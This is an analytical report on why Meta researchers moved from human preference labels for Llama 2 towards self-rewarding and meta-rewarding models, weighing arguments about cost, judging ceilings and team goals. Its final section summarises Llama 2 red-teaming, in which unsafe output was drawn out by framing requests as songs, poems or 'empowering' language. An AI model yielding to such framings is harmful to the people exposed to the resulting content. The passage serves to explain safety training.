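| 7B, judging steps | 51.3% | 53.8% | 54.2% | 55.7% |
| 72B, judging whole answers | 57.1% | 58.7% | 58.5% | 55.8% |
| 72B, judging steps | 55.9% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 60.6% |

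The averages give equal weight to two competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. For the 7B model, six more correct answers in those competitions account for over 60% of the improvement. The gains on MATH are more reliable because it is a much larger test. The 7B model improved from 69.5% to 73.3%, but the 72B model improved only from 75.6% to 76.6%. The models also learned to judge partly from outside sources. The researchers built the initial judging examples with a reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of human labels for solution steps, and had OpenAI's o1 write the explanations.

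Zhu and colleagues report a larger gain without step-by-step judging. Qwen3 4B improved from 62.4% to 69.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, after three rounds of training on ordinary questions from the same benchmark. At the start, its verdicts matched GPT-5's 89.4% of the time. The judging prompt asked only whether the answer was correct, unlike the original five-point rubric.

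## Explanations for the shift and the evidence for each

Researchers at Meta explained in papers, talks and interviews why they pursued the self-rewarding loop. Other explanations are inferences from dates, budgets and people's jobs. A strong track record can't explain the choice, because other researchers often saw the loop stall or break down.

### Whether human judgment sets a ceiling

Yuan and colleagues open their abstract by claiming that "to achieve superhuman agents, future models require superhuman feedback". They argue that human ability may limit a model trained on people's preferences. The Llama 2 team had argued six months earlier that training on human comparisons lets a model write better than its annotators. In July 2024 Thomas Scialom told Latent Space that such training can even produce superhuman abilities, because "I can actually annotate data beyond my own skills at creating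 them". In *SDS 713*, a 2023 SuperDataScience interview with Scialom, the host had also described RLHF as moving a model's output from the human average towards "excellent, often superhuman quality".

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Both groups accept that imitating human answers can improve a model only so far. Yuan and colleagues point out that SPIN, which always treats the human-written answer as the better one, stops helping once the model writes as well as people do. Suppose annotators write at level 5 on a ten-point scale but can reliably rank answers up to level 8. Their comparisons can take the model past 5, as the Llama 2 team said, but stop being informative near 8, as Yuan and colleagues said. The two groups disagree about how far apart those levels are, which depends on the task.

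Models are far from writing wedding toasts that people can't judge, and they may never reach that point, since a toast succeeds if people enjoy it. A superhuman judge of toasts could only be better at predicting how people will react. Long specialist answers are a harder case. In a July 2024 conference talk, Yuan and colleagues said that people find answers harder to process as models improve, especially long answers that need domain expertise. But the example on their slides is an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, which almost anyone could judge, and the slides give no measurement of where people start to fail.

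Comparisons also cost more as annotators become less accurate, because each needs more votes, but they can still be useful. If annotators pick the better answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of 15 votes is right about 95% of the time. If they pick it only 55% of the time, reaching 95% takes about 270 votes. More votes stop helping only when annotators do no better than chance or tend to make the same mistake, as they might with a false claim written confidently.

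As Llama 2-Chat improved, Meta's annotators marked more pairs of answers as near-ties. They may have been reaching the limit of their ability to judge, or the two model variants being compared may have been writing more similar answers. Scialom said in 2024 that he found it harder than before to write prompts that exposed differences between models. Using a model as the judge doesn't make weaknesses easier to find unless something also supplies harder prompts.

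The results mostly count against the idea that human judgment was the main obstacle. If it had been, self-judging should have helped most where people judge badly. On MT-Bench, the average grade for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose by 0.34 points between M1 and M3, compared with 0.55 for the other subjects. On AlpacaEval 2, Yuan and colleagues found especially clear gains on prompts that GPT-4 rated 5 to 7 out of 10 for complexity, which are somewhat harder than average but still within people's ability to judge.

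The experiments also couldn't have detected a superhuman judge. Yuan and colleagues measured the model's judging by its agreement with volunteers' rankings, so any disagreement counted as an error by the model, even if the volunteers were wrong.

The conference version of the paper is more cautious in places. It calls the human ceiling a hypothesis and describes the possible benefit as a reward model better than any that could be trained on the original human-written seed data alone. That is much easier to achieve than superhuman feedback, because the seed dataset was so small. The rise in judging accuracy from M1 to M3 gives this claim some support.

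Jason Weston, a co-author, described a fairly modest target in *Meta releases AI model that can check other AI models' work* (Paul, 2024), a Reuters report on the Self-Taught Evaluator. He hoped AI would get better at checking its work until it was "better than the average human", though he called self-evaluation crucial to reaching a superhuman level. A company can also get better judgments than the average annotator's by hiring specialists, as Meta later did when it used physicians to curate medical data.

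*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* connects the ceiling to what it calls the "Super Alignment" challenge, the problem of controlling AI whose actions people can't judge. Self-judging has a weakness there, because people who can't judge the answers can't check the model's scores against human rankings. Yuan and colleagues used that check to discover that their first rubric produced bad scores.

### Frozen reward models

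Yuan and colleagues also objected, in the abstract they posted online in January 2024, that "separate frozen reward models cannot then learn to improve during LLM training". They replaced this objection in the abstract they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July, writing that reward models "require additional human preferences data to further improve". The earlier wording is still in the online version, which they revised in March 2025.

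The criticism that reward models are frozen fits InstructGPT's single pass better than Llama 2. Meta's product group froze its reward models during each round of tuning, then retrained them on new labels. The self-rewarding judge was frozen in the same sense, since M1 scored all the pairs used to train M2 before that training began.

Both judges therefore changed between rounds, but only the product group needed new human comparisons to update its judge; the self-rewarding loop did not. The ICML abstract describes this difference correctly, and the body of the paper acknowledges that developers may repeat the labelling to improve a reward model.

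Even the ICML wording is slightly too strong, because a reward model can improve without new labels if it starts from a better base model. Ross Taylor, who led Meta's reasoning team and worked on Llama, described an experiment on this to Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. His team sampled answers from a Llama 2 model and used the same data to train reward models on several base models. Better base models produced better reward models. Taylor concluded that "the knowledge on how to judge is within the model itself".

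His experiment concerned reasoning, so its results may not apply to matters of taste. But Touvron and colleagues also found that larger reward models generally predicted human preferences better.

Yuan and colleagues call a judge that improves without human data "a clear advantage". Later evidence is mixed, since a frozen judge held up much better than a changing one when Zhu and colleagues attacked Llama 3.1 8B. Fresh human data was an expense for Meta, but Scialom said in July 2024 that the benefit of more annotation was "not plateauing yet".

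### Cost and speed

Researchers at Meta cited cost both in favor of human preference labels and in favor of replacing them. Touvron and colleagues praised reinforcement learning from human comparisons for its "cost and time effectiveness", while *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* calls human-generated data "costly and time-consuming". Both descriptions can be right, because paying people to compare answers costs less than paying them to write answers, and having a model score answers costs less still.

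The savings depend on whether one counts the human labels behind the other models involved:

| Model | Human data in its own fine-tuning | Human data inherited through other Meta models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 27,540 written answers and 1.4 million comparisons, plus public datasets | None reported |
| Self-rewarding M3 | 4,830 examples based on volunteers' answers and rankings | Llama 2-Chat's comparisons, through the prompts it wrote |
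| Final meta-rewarding model | Judging examples from the self-rewarding project | More than 10 million annotated examples, through Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Llama 2-Chat's comparisons, through the same prompts |

By this count, about seven times as many human-annotated examples contributed to the meta-rewarding model's training as to Llama 2-Chat's. Most of them were used to train Llama 3, whose weights the meta-rewarding model started from. Starting from those weights is a much stronger link to human annotation than using practice prompts from Llama 2-Chat.

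Still, Meta had already paid for those labels and could reuse them in a new experiment at no extra cost. That makes self-judging attractive to a research team, even if the method requires earlier human work. Self-judging also saves time, because Llama 2's labels arrived in weekly batches, while a self-rewarding round can start as soon as the previous model is ready.

Llama 2's preference labels were expensive compared with its computing. Pretraining the whole family took 3.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5 million at an assumed $1.50 per hour. Lambert estimates that the labels cost $6–8 million. The computing figure leaves out failed experiments and staff, but the comparison suggests that Meta had reason to look for cheaper labels.

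That reason weakened as the models grew. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so the larger model needed about 43 times as much computation. In the interview with Taylor, Lambert guessed that Meta was spending "$10 million plus" on preference data and would love to eliminate the expense. Taylor replied that he didn't know. If Lambert's guesses are roughly right, labels had become a much smaller share of the training cost by 2024.

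Meta kept buying human labels for Llama 3, which suggests that its product group either didn't trust machine judgment to replace them or didn't think the saving was worth the risk. Lambert thought human preference data "might be a leg that is hard to remove" and said nobody yet knew whether model judges could supply all of it. He suggested that human mistakes might follow a different pattern from a model's, and that the difference might somehow be useful.

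### Models that could judge, and cheaper training

In their ICML talk, Yuan and colleagues present self-rewarding as a combination of two things that already worked. Work on iterative RLHF had shown that models keep improving when they receive good judgments, and Llama 2 is one of the two examples on the slide. Researchers who used GPT-4 for evaluation had shown that a model can supply such judgments. On this account, the success of Meta's human labels was part of the argument for the new method.

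The combination left a gap because GPT-4's ability to judge well doesn't imply that Llama 2 can. Taylor said he had at first doubted that models could evaluate their own answers, at least in reasoning, but changed his mind after seeing how reliably better base models made better reward models. The self-rewarding experiments partly filled the gap with a rubric and 1,630 judging examples. They used the same pretrained Llama 2 that Meta's product group had in 2023, so the new capability came mainly from training and prompting and didn't require a stronger model.

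Taylor also gave an example of how much a good judge might help. Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released in 2022, solved about 48% of the GSM8K mathematics problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one correct answer for 98% of them, so the remaining task was to recognise it. Self-judging has done little for this kind of problem, though, so the example is a better argument for answer keys and trained reward models than for self-judging.

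Training had also come to require less computation. Yuan and colleagues note that Google's researchers found it computationally demanding to run a model judge inside PPO, which needs scores throughout training. With iterative DPO, the model can score all the answers before training on them. Taylor thought outsiders read too much into a company's choice of DPO or PPO, which can depend on practicality, internal politics or "which researcher is in charge".

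Better LLM judges and training that needed less compute made the self-rewarding experiments possible in January 2024, but they don't explain why anyone wanted to remove people from the process. Llama 3's product team also switched to DPO but used it with human comparisons.

### Two groups with different jobs

Scialom was responsible for a model that had to follow instructions and compete with GPT-3.5, while the self-rewarding researchers needed a new result that would interest other researchers. Much of the apparent shift could come from comparing these two jobs, rather than from a change in Meta's view of human labels.

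Scialom's career is a small example of how budgets influence methods. Before joining Meta, he wrote papers that replaced the human in the training loop with a model that distinguished good text from bad. He told Latent Space that OpenAI's early work on human feedback had inspired this work, but that academics couldn't pay for annotation as OpenAI did, so he looked for a way to simulate it. At Meta, he had the money to buy human labels and did so.

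Accounts of Meta in early 2023 also suggest that the company was still debating whether to train on preferences at all, and had little reason yet to choose between human and machine judgments. Taylor recalls that many senior people there saw reinforcement learning as a dead end and favoured SFT alone. The former Galactica team, which came to lead Llama's post-training, disagreed. Because Galactica had fabricated answers, they wanted an objective that would teach models to "know what they don't know".

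Taylor describes FAIR as a very bottom-up organisation, which fits a project that grew out of its members' earlier papers. Weston's talks present self-rewarding as one part of a long research programme. According to an attendee's notes in *Advanced LLM Agents MOOC* (2025), he said in a lecture at Berkeley that his goal was an AI that "trains" itself as much as possible, including by setting its own tasks. *Self-Improvement of LLMs* (Weston, 2025), the abstract of a talk at Columbia University that December, argues that a fully intelligent system should be able to improve every part of itself. Traditional learning algorithms update a model's weights but leave its training data and loss function fixed. Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding matter to this programme because they let the model change its data and rewards as well, which would be a reason to study them even if human labels cost nothing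 and contained no errors.

The two groups overlapped. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, list their affiliation as Meta GenAI. They include Richard Yuanzhe Pang, the second author of the self-rewarding paper, and Rui Hou and Melanie Kambadur, who had worked on Llama 2. They open by calling reward modelling "crucial" for aligning models with human preferences, and propose to improve it with critiques that the model writes itself. Their collaboration makes it hard to describe this work as one group defeating the other.

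Llama 3 and meta-rewarding could appear in the same month with such different sources of feedback because they had different purposes. Machine judgment did take on a larger role in the products, though. Llama 3's developers used models to write and filter far more of the training data than Llama 2's developers had, while still using human comparisons.

### Rivals' terms and the goal of general intelligence

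Meta could have avoided both human labels and self-judging by training on answers or judgments from GPT-4, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. Many smaller developers did so anyway, and Scialom told Latent Space that most of the open models that overtook Llama 2 in the following months had learned from GPT-4. Meta's size would have made it a much more obvious target for a complaint.

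This may well have influenced both groups, but nobody involved gives it as a reason. The closest thing to evidence is the self-rewarding paper's results table, which marks models trained on a stronger model's output. Yuan and colleagues contrast these with their own model, which generates its own answers and rewards, but they do so to show what the method can achieve and don't mention licences. They also didn't avoid rivals' models altogether, since they used Claude 2 to help decide when to stop training.

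Restrictions on using the output of rivals' models could explain why neither group took the easiest shortcut, which was to use that output. They can't explain why the two groups chose differently, since neither human annotation nor self-judging relies on it.

Meta's Llama 2 licence similarly barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models, except Llama 2 and its derivatives. With Llama 3.1, Meta changed the licence to explicitly allow developers to generate synthetic training data. This helped outsiders who wanted to use a strong open model to write or judge their data, but Meta's own researchers had never needed permission to train on Llama's output.

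Mark Zuckerberg's announcement in January 2024 that Meta would try to build general intelligence and make it open source may also have influenced the shift. The self-rewarding paper went online on January 18, and the news aggregator daily.dev notes that the two coincided. The paper's focus on "superhuman agents" also fits Meta's newly announced goal.

The dates make it unlikely that the announcement caused the research. Yuan and colleagues had already trained and tested a 70-billion-parameter model over several rounds, and their method built on work that Weston's group had published since 2022. The announcement may have brought the paper more attention, and perhaps more support inside Meta, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

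### Why the safety signal didn't move with the method

None of these explanations required the researchers to drop safety. Yuan and colleagues define the first skill they want from the model as giving a "high quality, helpful, and harmless response", but their rubric has no point for harmlessness, and they left safety training to future work. In the ICML version, they added "in the best case" to their hope that safety would improve along with the judge.

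"Self-Rewarding Language Models" doesn't explain why its rubric omits safety, but there are several likely practical reasons. Its main benchmark didn't measure safety, a research model didn't have to pass a release review, and Meta's safety comparisons weren't public. Because each answer received a single score, including safety would also have required a rule for trading helpfulness against harm, as Llama 2's combined reward did. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon would score badly on coverage and usefulness, so Meta would have had to change those existing criteria as well as add one for safety.

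Safety judgments also depend more than helpfulness judgments on a policy the company chooses. A model can learn a fair amount from ordinary text about what people find useful, but not whether Meta wants medical advice to carry a disclaimer. Someone has to write that standard down, for example in a rubric. Meta later moved towards written principles for Muse Spark, but the Open Assistant seed data contained no equivalent of Meta's detailed safety guidelines.

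The prompts may have been the largest obstacle. Llama 2's safety signal came from people who attacked the model as well as people who labelled its answers. The red team, which included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights, found that early versions often produced unsafe material when asked for it as a song or poem, or when the request used positive, "empowering" language. The product group used these findings in further training, and each new candidate model resisted about 90% of the attacks that had worked in earlier exercises.

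A self-rewarding loop replaces the people who label responses but not the people who write adversarial prompts. If Llama 2-Chat's prompts are polite questions about basil and photography, even a perfect safety judge has almost nothing to correct. When Weston and his colleagues added safety to the reward in 2025, with WaltzRL, they took their adversarial prompts from existing collections.
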